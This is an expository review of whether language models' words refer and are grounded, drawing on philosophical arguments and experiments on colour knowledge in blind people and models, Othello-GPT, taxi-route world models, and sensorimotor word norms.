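In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, a woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally think she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false. If so, the meaning of "bat" depended on what she intended, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

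They extend the point to all words. The same marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which one she is using. For example, "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English.

The intention need not be conscious. On their account, Sita implicitly intends to talk about the mammal if a thought containing her concept of the mammal leads her to say "bat". They deny that a model has anything similar, partly because "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. But that is true only of the word's initial vector. Later steps in the network mix in information from the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about baseball.

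Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a stronger point when they add that vectors, like marks, could be interpreted in many ways. But this is the vector grounding problem again. If training can make an internal state be about the mammal, and that state causes the output "bat", then the model has something very like the implicit intention they require. To rule this out, they would have to show either that no state of a model is about bats, or that intention requires more than such a state causing a word. Coelho Mollo and Millière would have to show that training produces such states for ordinary words as well as for board positions.

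### Reference through other speakers

Another argument for reference does not depend on a theory of a model's internal states. According to semantic externalists, facts outside a speaker's head help determine what her words refer to. Saul Kripke applied this idea to names in 1970 lectures later published as *Naming and Necessity*. Parents name a baby, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Someone at the far end of this chain can use the name to refer to the person the parents named, even if she knows almost nothing about him and most of what she believes about him is false.

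Hilary Putnam made a similar point about common nouns in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two trees were the same. Yet his word "elm" referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, because other people in his community could tell them apart and he relied on their usage. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) applies externalism to language models. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from the paper, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She has never heard of Peano, but she repeats the claim to her teacher. The claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, so she must be referring to him. Her word gets its reference from the community she learned it from. Mandelkern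 and Linzen argue that a model's words can get their reference in the same way, because its training data consist of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". If they are right, the octopus could also refer to coconuts.

It is less clear what a system has to do to join the chain. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since many speakers couldn't describe it. They think it need only be a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They admit they have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they see none that models can't.

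Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention would not determine which kind of bat a speaker means. That objection is fair for ambiguous words but much weaker for "Peano". A bigger worry is that, without some further requirement, far too many things would refer. A program that picks words at random from a dictionary also takes in words with a history of meaningful use, yet Coelho Mollo and Millière count the output of a random sentence generator as meaningless until a person interprets it. Externalists need to explain what a language model does that this program doesn't.

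Even if a model's word "elm" refers to elms, the model may not be able to recognize one. Imagine that someone gives Putnam photographs of ten elms and ten beeches and asks him to pick out the ten elms. By guessing, he would get about five right on average. The other five choices would be mistakes only because his word "elm" already refers to elms. If he had been using it to mean any tree that is either an elm or a beech, every choice would have been correct. The ability to recognize elms can also exist without a word for them. A pigeon that had learned to peck only at pictures of elms could sort the photographs.

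So a model's failure to pick out elms would be weak evidence that its word "elm" doesn't refer. It would be much better evidence that the model lacks what Marconi calls referential competence, the ability to apply words to things. A text-only model might do better than Putnam, because it can learn from text that elm leaves are usually lopsided at the base. But to use that description on a real tree, it would need to recognise a lopsided leaf.

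## Colour learned from language by blind people and text-only models

Someone born blind can use "red" to refer to red things even though she can't pick them out herself, much as Putnam could with "elm". Nobody can feel or hear a colour, so what she knows about red must come largely from what other people say. Her knowledge therefore gives some idea of how much a learner can get from language without sight. The comparison with a text-only model is imperfect, though, because she also has touch, hearing and a life among coloured objects.

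John Locke thought that a blind person could learn very little about colour from language. He argued that a blind man told that marigolds are yellow might think "yellow" meant their texture. Later research suggests that blind people can learn much more. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, describe a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who knew that only physical things have colours and that people perceive them only with their eyes. Blind adults know that orange is like red and unlike blue. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, report that many people born blind associate colours with adjectives, such as red with "hot", much as sighted people do.

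### The colours of animals

Kim and her co-authors asked how blind people acquire such knowledge. Blind people might remember descriptions, such as "elephants are grey". If so, they should agree with sighted people most about the features that are easiest to describe.

Twenty blind and twenty sighted adults sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour. To measure how easy each feature is to describe, the researchers had the sighted people describe their piles. They then calculated the chance that two words drawn at random from the descriptions would match. For example, if seven people call an animal's pile "white" and three call it "pale", that chance is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or 0.53. The last two columns below give the average correlation between one person's sorting and the sighted group's.

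| Feature | Ease of description | Sighted person with sighted group | Blind person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Colour was by far the easiest feature to describe, but blind and sighted people disagreed about it most. When sorting animals by colour, sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals. The blind group's piles tended slightly to follow how closely the animals are related, and showed no such colour groupings.

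Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of the blind participants said hippos have fur, a sensible guess about a land mammal. When asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear differed most in shape from the other two, most sighted people chose the wolf and most blind people chose the gorilla. This kind of inference works fairly well for shape and texture but fails for colour, because white animals have little else in common.

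The first of two other explanations is that people may rarely mention a colour, even when it is easy to describe, because most listeners already know it. Most people know that polar bears are white, for example. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this explanation, but some has since come from studies of language models. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that some smaller models give "green" as the colour of a banana, apparently because people mention unusual colours more often than usual ones.

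The second explanation, from Locke, is that a sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect the word "white" to a memory of the colour, while a blind person can connect it only to other words. This is Harnad's dictionary problem in a human learner. Kim and colleagues say that their data cannot fully rule out this explanation.

A second study by Kim's group, published in 2021, separated facts about particular colours from knowledge of how colour works. Barratt's *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (2021) reports that only half of the 20 blind participants said bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the 19 sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought this less likely for two books.

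The researchers then invented objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem called an "Enly" that the islanders used for power. Participants estimated how likely the next object of the same kind was to have the same colour. The two groups again answered similarly. Neither could have heard about these objects before, so they must have had a general idea of why things have the colours they do.

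That is impressive, but it doesn't require knowing what any colour looks like. The answers would presumably have been the same if the gem had been red. Brain studies also suggest that blind and sighted people both have colour knowledge derived from language, and that people who have seen colours have a sensory form of it too, according to a review by Bi cited in *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*.

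### How many colours an object has

Hauptman and her co-authors gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 the same task as blind and sighted people. Nineteen people born blind and 59 sighted people estimated how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours makes one object more useful, as with a fairy tale book or fruit candies. For the other object, such as an instruction manual or mild painkillers, extra colours are irrelevant or distracting.

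The researchers rescaled each person's estimates, since some people give higher numbers than others, and then compared rankings using Spearman's correlation. They also compared the differences within pairs, such as the estimate for the fairy tale book minus the estimate for the manual. This is a finer test because the two objects in a pair have roughly the same shape.

| Comparison | All 60 objects | Differences within the 30 pairs |
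|---|---|---|
| Sighted with sighted | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind with sighted | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blind with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sighted with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The figures for all 60 objects are averages of individual people's correlations, while those for the pairs are correlations between group averages. Every correlation is statistically reliable except the 0.23 between GPT-4 and sighted people.

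Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all estimated more colours for objects that benefit from having many, and by a similar amount. Hauptman and colleagues think that blind people work this out from the maker's purpose. A separate group rated how much having many colours would help each object's function, and these ratings correlated 0.82 with blind people's estimates. But they correlated 0.84 with the estimates of sighted people, who can presumably just remember fairy tale books they have seen. So the correlation mainly shows that objects that benefit from many colours tend to have many. Participants' explanations are better evidence that blind people reason from purpose. One blind participant said that colours "grab a kid's attention", whereas a sighted one said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful.

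Hauptman and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 does not fully match human performance, because 0.50 is lower than 0.59 and 0.72. This comparison seems unfair to GPT-4. The two higher figures come from comparing each person with the average of 40 sighted people, and averaging removes individual quirks. The 0.50 comes from comparing each person with GPT-4 alone.

A fairer comparison uses the average correlation between two people in the same group, which can be calculated from the paper's figures. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement within a group, was 0.54 for the blind group and 0.57 for the 19 sighted people. In a group of m people, the average correlation between two members is (mW − 1) / (m − 1), which gives about 0.51 for the blind group and 0.55 for the sighted group. GPT-4 therefore agreed with a typical person about as well as two people in the same group agreed with each other.

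GPT-4's within-pair differences resembled blind people's much more than sighted people's, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.23. Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, suggests when applied to the published figures that chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. Still, there were only thirty pairs, and GPT-4's estimate for one of them, scrapbooking tape, was almost five standard deviations above its average, while sighted people's was below theirs. A pair that comes top of one ranking and bottom of the other can lower a correlation over thirty pairs by about 0.19.

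Two other studies make the resemblance to blind people more plausible. *Embodied language of emotions* compared people's judgements of which emotions go with which parts of the body with estimates from a model of word statistics, and found a correlation of 0.38 for people born blind and 0.29 for sighted people. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* reports that blind people recognise words faster when they have many close neighbours in such a model, and that this effect is weaker in sighted people. Blind people may rely more on patterns in language, which would make their answers more like a language model's.

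But similar answers can come from different methods. Hauptman and colleagues admit that GPT-4 may be recalling descriptions where a blind person makes an inference. GPT-4 can give "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, while half the blind participants in the 2021 study didn't say that bananas are yellow. Inference is less necessary for a model trained on far more text than anyone could hear or read. GPT-4's explanations don't reveal its method either. It justified its estimate for instruction manuals by writing "Most I've seen", as a sighted person might. Invented objects like the Enly would be a better test, because there are no descriptions of them to recall.

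### Whether GPT-4 learned from text alone

These results bear on grounding only if GPT-4 learned about colour from text. Hauptman and colleagues call their version "text-only" and say it was trained only on text. Other papers differ on how GPT-4 in general learned about colour. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss group GPT-4 with "language-vision models". They find that its ratings of how strongly colours go with concepts correlate well with people's, and attribute this to patterns across both language and vision. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) instead treat the answers of models like GPT-4 as information extracted from text.

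A model that accepts only text may still have learned from images. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023 as a model that could take both as input, but Hauptman and colleagues used a version that accepted only text. OpenAI has not published the details of its training data, so describing this version as trained only on text is an assumption.

If images had strongly influenced its answers, we might expect GPT-4 to resemble sighted people more than blind people. The within-pair results show the opposite, but this is only weak evidence that images contributed little, partly because images don't guarantee human-like colour associations. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) had 162 CLIP-type models match words to 480 colours from a board game. The models did well with concrete things such as foods and plants, but defaulted to blue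 for some abstract words.

The blind participants are therefore better evidence than GPT-4 that people can learn about colour without seeing it. To find out what text alone can teach a model, researchers need models that were more clearly trained only on text.

### Colour distances inside a model

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared older text-only models' representations of colour terms with CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. Its three coordinates measure lightness, position between green and red, and position between blue and yellow. A distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable.

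According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), Abdou and colleagues used representational similarity analysis and linear probes and found that the models captured some aspects of this space. Abdou and colleagues thought a perfect match unlikely, because people use colour words for more than pointing out colours and because many things besides perception influence language. Researchers have since reported related findings for other language models.

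Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, examined each layer, or stage of processing, in six newer models, five text-only ones from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and one vision-language model. The inputs were people's descriptions of colours, such as "dark green", each paired with the CIELAB coordinates of the colour it described. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of a description's tokens to get one vector for the whole phrase.

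They compared these vectors with the colours using kernel alignment, which is a relative of representational similarity analysis. It works as follows:

1. Measure the distance d between every two items, separately in the model and in colour space.
2. Turn each distance into a similarity, exp(−d² / 2σ²), where σ is the median distance in that system. An item's similarity to itself is 1, and very distant items have a similarity near 0.
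3. Put each system's similarities in a square table. From every entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table.
4. Divide every entry by the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, so that the two tables have the same overall size.
5. Multiply each entry in one table by the matching entry in the other and add up the results.

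The score is 1 if the final tables are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose that in colour space the similarity of red and orange is 0.8, and the similarity of blue to each of them is 0.2. A model with the same three similarities scores 1. A model with a similarity of 0.8 for red and blue and 0.2 for the other two pairs groups the wrong colours together but still scores 0.54.

The wrong model scores so well mainly because the table also includes each colour's similarity to itself. These entries make up a third of the table with three colours, but less than 1% with 122. Scores from small and large sets are therefore hard to compare. Loyola and colleagues dealt with this by cutting their large English set to 122 descriptions, the same size as their reference set of standard colour chips.

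On these reduced sets, the text-only models' alignment peaked at only 0.20 to 0.26, then fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 at the last layer. According to the paper's abstract, alignment peaks in intermediate layers, but in the detailed results the peak is close to the start. For the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the peak is at layer 0, before the model has combined the words with one another.

A peak at layer 0 suggests that much of the alignment could come from repeated words. "Dark green" and "light green" describe similar colours and also share a word. Averaging the word vectors in each phrase would bring the two phrases close together even if the vector for "green" were random. Consistent with this, descriptions containing a basic colour word, such as "green" or "pink", reached peaks of 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for descriptions without one. Repeating the measurement with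 a random vector for each word would show how much of the alignment comes from repeated words.

However, a low score doesn't show that a model knows little about colour, because even a sighted reader couldn't recover the colours from some of the names. The English descriptions include "shark skin", and a second set of names that people had posted online includes the French for "girlfriend" and the Portuguese for "drinking water". Scores for blind and sighted people who had read the same descriptions would help interpret the models' scores.

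Loyola and colleagues also compared a model's representations of the same colours described in different languages. The alignment was 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. They conclude that the models learn a colour geometry that is partly shared across languages but only weakly perceptual. This is plausible, since people who speak different languages often put colour words in similar contexts. However, the sets of colours that two languages share may be small, and small sets raise the score, which could explain some of the difference between 0.6 and 0.2.

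### How a probe can succeed when alignment is weak

Loyola and colleagues also trained probes to read colour properties from the same vectors. The best probe, on layer 6 of the Mistral model, classified colours as warm or cool with 96.7% accuracy. The best figures for the Llama and Qwen models were 95.0% and 90.8%. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

These results are compatible with weak alignment because a probe can use only a small part of each vector, while kernel alignment depends on distances between whole vectors. Suppose each description's vector contains 100 numbers. The first is 1 for warm colours and −1 for cool ones, and the other 99 vary with things unrelated to colour, such as how formal the phrase is. A warm and a cool description differ by 2 on the first number, which adds 4 to their squared distance. If each of the other numbers adds 2 on average, together they add 198.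 Colour then accounts for about 2% of the squared distance and barely affects the alignment. But a probe trained on labelled examples can put all its weight on the first number and classify every description correctly as warm or cool.

The warm–cool task is also much easier than reproducing a colour space. A probe can separate red and yellow from blue without any information about whether orange looks more like red than yellow does. Repeated words again help the probe, since 2,916 of the 4,677 English descriptions contain a basic colour word. Once it has learned from the labels that "green" is usually cool and "pink" usually warm, it can classify many new descriptions correctly. The high accuracy may therefore show little more than that the model's vectors preserve which words a description contains.

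Loyola and colleagues' results only loosely fit their stronger claim that probes do best exactly where alignment peaks. The Mistral model's alignment with the English descriptions peaked at layer 0, not layer 6. They report a correlation of 0.70 between alignment and accuracy across layers, but only for one model on one set of descriptions. Of 120 correlations between measures of geometry and accuracy on the tasks, 15 (12.5%) were significant, compared with about 6 expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

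It is also unclear what happens to colour information in later layers. The vectors there differ mostly along fewer directions, so colour could still be present but affect the distances less. But the probes also become less accurate, which suggests some of the information is lost or harder to read out. Loyola and colleagues think this happens because the later layers prepare to predict the next word, which doesn't require keeping similar colours close together.

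So a model could produce these results through distributional competence alone. Kernel alignment and representational similarity analysis could both miss a shifted colour wheel. A probe connects words to colours, but only through labels that people supply. If a model were told which colours a few words name and then worked out the rest, that would be harder to explain by distributional competence alone.

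## Directions on a grid and other worlds rebuilt from text

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) told text-only models what a few words refer to, then tested them on related words. A person who learns which way is north can work out which way is south. Patel and Pavlick wanted to know whether a model could do the same, using only what it had learned from text about how such words are related.

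They used the eight compass directions, six spatial terms such as "left" and "top", and 367 colour names. For directions and spatial terms, the "world" is a grid of zeros with a single 1, and the position of the 1 determines the right word. For colours, it is a code giving the red, green and blue values. Here is a grid prompt in their format, with two examples instead of the usual 20:

```
World:
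[0. 1. 0.]
[0. 0. 0.]
[0. 0. 0.]
Answer: north

World:
[0. 0. 0.]
[0. 0. 1.]
[0. 0. 0.]
Answer: east

World:
[0. 0. 0.]
[0. 0. 0.]
[0. 1. 0.]
Answer:
```

The right answer is "south", which isn't in the prompt, so the model must have learned how "south" relates to "north" and "east" during training.

### Rotated and random worlds

A model might also answer from memory, because web pages contain labelled grids and many tables of colour codes. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick repeated the test in rotated worlds, where every word moves to a new place but the relations among the words stay the same. They turned the compass and the colour space by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and swapped pairs such as "left" and "right". They also made random worlds, where they assigned words to places without regard to those relations. With four directions, the answers might look like this:

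| Position of the 1 | Original | Rotated by 90° | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (example given) | north | west | east |
| Right (example given) | east | north | west |
| Bottom (no example) | south | east | south |
| Left (no example) | west | south | north |

A model that memorised the usual positions would fail in the rotated world, where all of them are wrong. A model that guessed a direction missing from the examples would do about equally well in all three worlds. A model that matches the relations among words to the relations among places should do well in the original and rotated worlds but badly in the random one, where the remaining answers can't be worked out from the examples.

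In the main test, the examples covered one part of the compass, such as north, northeast and east, and the questions covered another, such as south, southwest and west. The colour examples were six basic colours and 57 shades close to one of them, and the questions covered colours farther from that one. The table shows the percentage of first answers that were right. The four smaller models are versions of GPT-2, and the largest is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

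| Parameters | Compass, original | Compass, rotated | Compass, random | Colours, original | Colours, rotated | Colours, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 11 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| 355 million | 10 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 774 million | 13 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| 1.5 billion | 13 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 175 billion | 30 | 29 | 8 | 23 | 21 | 11 |

The GPT-2 models did about as well as picking one of the eight directions at random, which would be right 12.5% of the time. GPT-3 scored 30%, did almost as well when the compass was rotated, and fell to 8% in the random world. Its scores for spatial terms in the same three conditions were similar, at 28%, 27% and 13%. So neither memorised positions nor guessing by elimination explains its performance.

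Still, 30% is not high. GPT-3 reached 60% on the compass when any of its three likeliest answers counted, but three different random guesses among eight directions would succeed 37.5% of the time. The colour scores are also generous, because "blue" counted as correct for "dark blue" and every prompt included blue as an example. When Patel and Pavlick required the exact name, GPT-3 scored 19% in the original world, 20% in the rotated worlds and 8% in the random one. It is unclear how it reached even 8% in the random world, where new names can't be worked out, but it still scored more than twice as high in the rotated worlds.

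When the examples contained only north, south, east and west, GPT-3 named compound directions such as "northeast" correctly 12% of the time, no better than guessing, even though these compounds combine words from the examples. It did better when the examples included a compound, so it may have failed earlier simply because it didn't treat compounds as possible answers.

The rotation result is good evidence that GPT-3 learned from text how these words are related. But if GPT-3 had also relied on its own link between "north" and the top of a grid, calling the top "west" should have caused errors, and it apparently didn't. The examples supplied the link, much as knowing horses and stripes gives meaning to "zebra" in Harnad's example. So a text-only model can learn how direction words relate to each other without learning which way each one points on a grid, and a few examples are enough to supply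 the rest.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes one way a model could store spatial relations. If the vector for "right" is the exact reverse of the vector for "left", each vector determines the other.

### Newer models and layouts described in a prompt

GPT-3 could have learned how compass words are related during its training. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested models on relations that existed only in the prompt. They placed unrelated common words on a hidden line or grid, then listed the words in an order that revealed which were neighbours. As the list grew, the arrangement of the words' vectors inside open models such as Gemma 3 came to match the hidden layout.

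However, the models could rarely use it. The prompt went on to give examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. The open models got about 40% right on the smaller grid and mostly did worse elsewhere. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both leading models in 2025, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt gave every word's coordinates, the Gemini models made almost no mistakes, so the rule was not the difficulty. The result is also a reason for caution about representational similarity analysis, because a model can have the right distances among its vectors and still be unable to use them.

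Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, gave 13 models descriptions of 100 simulated homes, written in ordinary language. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89% of questions about stated facts, but only about a quarter of questions that required imagining the scene from another viewpoint. Every model that did reasonably well on the stated facts showed a similar drop.

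People who received only the text scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages tested, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the limits of working memory. A score of zero in every language could also mean that the questions were too hard or the marking too strict. In either case, the drop in the models' scores is poor evidence that the models lack something people get from having a body and moving through rooms.

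### The board inside an Othello model

Patel and Pavlick's prompt shows the model the layout, whereas Othello-GPT, Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest example, had to recover the layout from a list of moves. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller set of tournament games. Each move was a single token naming a square, and nothing in the training data indicated which squares were neighbours.

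The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the tournament version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't memorised whole games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. This copy chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read from the model's vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Because these probes were small neural networks themselves, they might have computed part of the board state rather than just reading it from the vectors. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) describes a follow-up study in which much simpler probes worked when trained to detect whether a disc belonged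 to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white.

A probe can also read out information that the model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the model's vectors until the probe read out a changed board, for example with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. If the model uses this internal board, its predicted moves should then be the legal moves for the changed board. Measured against the changed board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the alteration and 0.12 after it, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. For boards that no legal game could produce, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised games can't explain this, because no game in the training data contained those boards.

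In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a model on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with the names of the squares scrambled. The vectors that marked the state of each square looked unrelated across the two games, with a similarity of 0.03. Rotating one set onto the other raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors given the same treatment. The model had learned the same board under two sets of names. This resembles Patel and Pavlick's result with the rotated compass, where the structure also did not depend on which name went with which place.

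Yuan and Søgaard replicated the basic result with seven language models. After training on all the random games, every model chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 3–6%, and for tournament games it was 22–37%.

Yuan and Søgaard also report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding" and offer this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. But the method they describe maps one model's vectors onto another's, and both models learned from lists of Othello moves. The two models' vectors align because the models learned similar structure, but the method doesn't match either model to an actual board.

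*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses AI researcher Andrew Ng's claim that the Othello work shows language models build world models, and so in some sense understand the world. The paper accepts that Othello-GPT uses an internal board, but argues that calling the board a world model brings us no closer to understanding.

### The map inside a taxi model

Choosing legal moves can be weak evidence that a model represents the world internally. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

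A more realistic test used taxi routes in Manhattan, represented as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast". One model trained on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks through the city. All three nearly always chose a possible next turn, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest.

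Vafa and colleagues then tested the model on pairs of different routes that had reached the same intersection and were headed for the same destination. A model with an accurate map should allow the same continuations after both routes. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones.

| Training routes | Same continuations allowed | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
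|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 5% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The detours in this table are random. When the researchers instead always substituted the turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, the random-walk model's score at the 75% detour rate fell to 51%. The street map they reconstructed from this model's routes included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Adding random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to Manhattan, so they concluded that the model's errors were not just occasional slips in following a good map.

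Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) examined the inside of the same random-walk model and found a good map after all. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's current position from the model's vectors with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the position stored in the model to a different intersection one turn from the destination. The model then chose the correct turn from the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 0% without the change.

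They attribute the bad routes to the model losing track of its location. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. On long journeys, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for another can take over. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection but not at the current one.

Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 of the route pairs and found that the model represented the right intersection at the end of both routes in all of them, including the 94 pairs that failed Vafa and colleagues' test. The failures arose later, as the routes continued. Strengthening the correct position signal after every turn raised the test score from 0.52 to 0.69, and success under the harshest detours from 63% to 72%. This supports the explanation, but the model still fails fairly often, however good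 its internal map is.

The original verdict largely holds for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of intersections from the shortest-route model and 17% from the model trained with traffic. Othello models show a similar split. Vafa and colleagues tested whether these models allowed the same continuations after different openings that led to the same board. The model trained on random games scored 0.98, and the one trained on tournament games scored 0.00. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* that small models trained on random walks formed a coordinate system, while those trained to reach goals kept relying on the list of past directions.

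People write with a purpose, so ordinary text is more like tournament games than random walks. The clear board representation in Othello-GPT may therefore overstate what a model can learn from ordinary text. But the sets of random games and random walks were also much larger, so the amount of data could explain part of the difference.

### When the world is also made of symbols

All of these worlds consist of symbols. The grid is a string of digits, the colours are number codes, and the taxi's turns are tokens. Another city with the same street layout as Manhattan would produce the same sequences, so nothing in the model's training could make its map represent Manhattan rather than that city. This may not matter for Othello, where a move has little meaning beyond its role in the game, but "north" is also a direction in which people can walk.

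One could reply that Patel and Pavlick's experiment lacks only a connection between the grid and a real room, and that the model needs no further ability. Suppose a pressure-sensitive floor printed the grid, with a 1 wherever someone was standing. GPT-3 would receive the same prompt and need the same skill, but "south" would now be right only if a person was standing at the south end of the room. The reply seems right for a grid with a single 1, but a photograph contains far more detail, and Patel and Pavlick doubt that numbers written out as text could capture enough of it.

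## Rating how words are seen, smelled and acted on

A grid of digits can stand in for the world when the words are compass directions, because each direction has an exact place among the others. Most words lack such exact relations, so psychologists ask people how strongly they experience the meaning of a word such as "breakfast" through each sense and each part of the body. The average ratings are called sensorimotor norms. The best-known set, the Lancaster norms, covers about 40,000 English words on eleven scales from 0 to 5. Six scales are for the senses, including interoception (feelings inside the body, such as hunger), and five are for actions with different parts of the body.

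Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from Mandarin speakers on the same eleven scales for *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*. The middle column below gives the averages for the Mandarin word for "breakfast".

| Experienced through | People's rating | Predicted from text |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 3.60 | 3.26 |
| Hearing | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| Taste | 4.50 | 3.04 |
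| Smell | 3.90 | 2.31 |
| Touch | 2.70 | 1.55 |
| Feelings inside the body | 2.95 | 2.37 |
| Leg or foot | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Hand or arm | 2.65 | 1.90 |
| Mouth or throat | 3.80 | 2.58 |
| Head | 2.15 | 1.60 |
| Torso | 1.45 | 1.35 |

The last column comes from word vectors learned from Chinese web pages and news, without any images. For each scale, Chen and colleagues predicted a word's rating from a weighted sum of the numbers in its vector. They fitted the weights on nine-tenths of the words and predicted ratings for the rest, so the weights used to predict the ratings for "breakfast" were fitted without them. The prediction gets the general pattern of ratings right but badly understates taste and smell.

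Across 2,859 words, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with people's ratings, ranging from 0.78 for sight to 0.39 for taste. Representational similarity analysis of the whole profiles gave 0.54. Undisclosed training on images can't explain these results, though it might explain GPT-4's. But the human ratings supplied the link between the vectors and the senses, as labels do for a probe, so the result mainly shows that words with similar sensory profiles occur in similar contexts.

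Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, did much the same for 34,110 English words and phrases, using vectors from three older text-only models. For each model, their best formula had an average squared error 39% to 46% lower than guessing the average profile for every word. The errors were smallest for taste and smell, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that text captures these senses well, whereas Chen and colleagues found the lowest correlation for taste. The choice of measure probably explains much of this disagreement. More than 80% of the Mandarin words scored below 1 for taste, so a formula that predicted a low number for every word would usually have a small error, even though it could not rank the words.

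Gupta and colleagues also tried invented words such as "crilollering", which their formula gave the highest possible score for hearing. They showed 281 students seven invented words at a time and asked which three most related to a given sense or body part. The students' choices correlated with the predictions on six of the eleven scales, most strongly (0.73) for feelings inside the body. The model cannot have memorised a description of "crilollering", but the word closely resembles "hollering", and both the students and the model could have relied on that resemblance.

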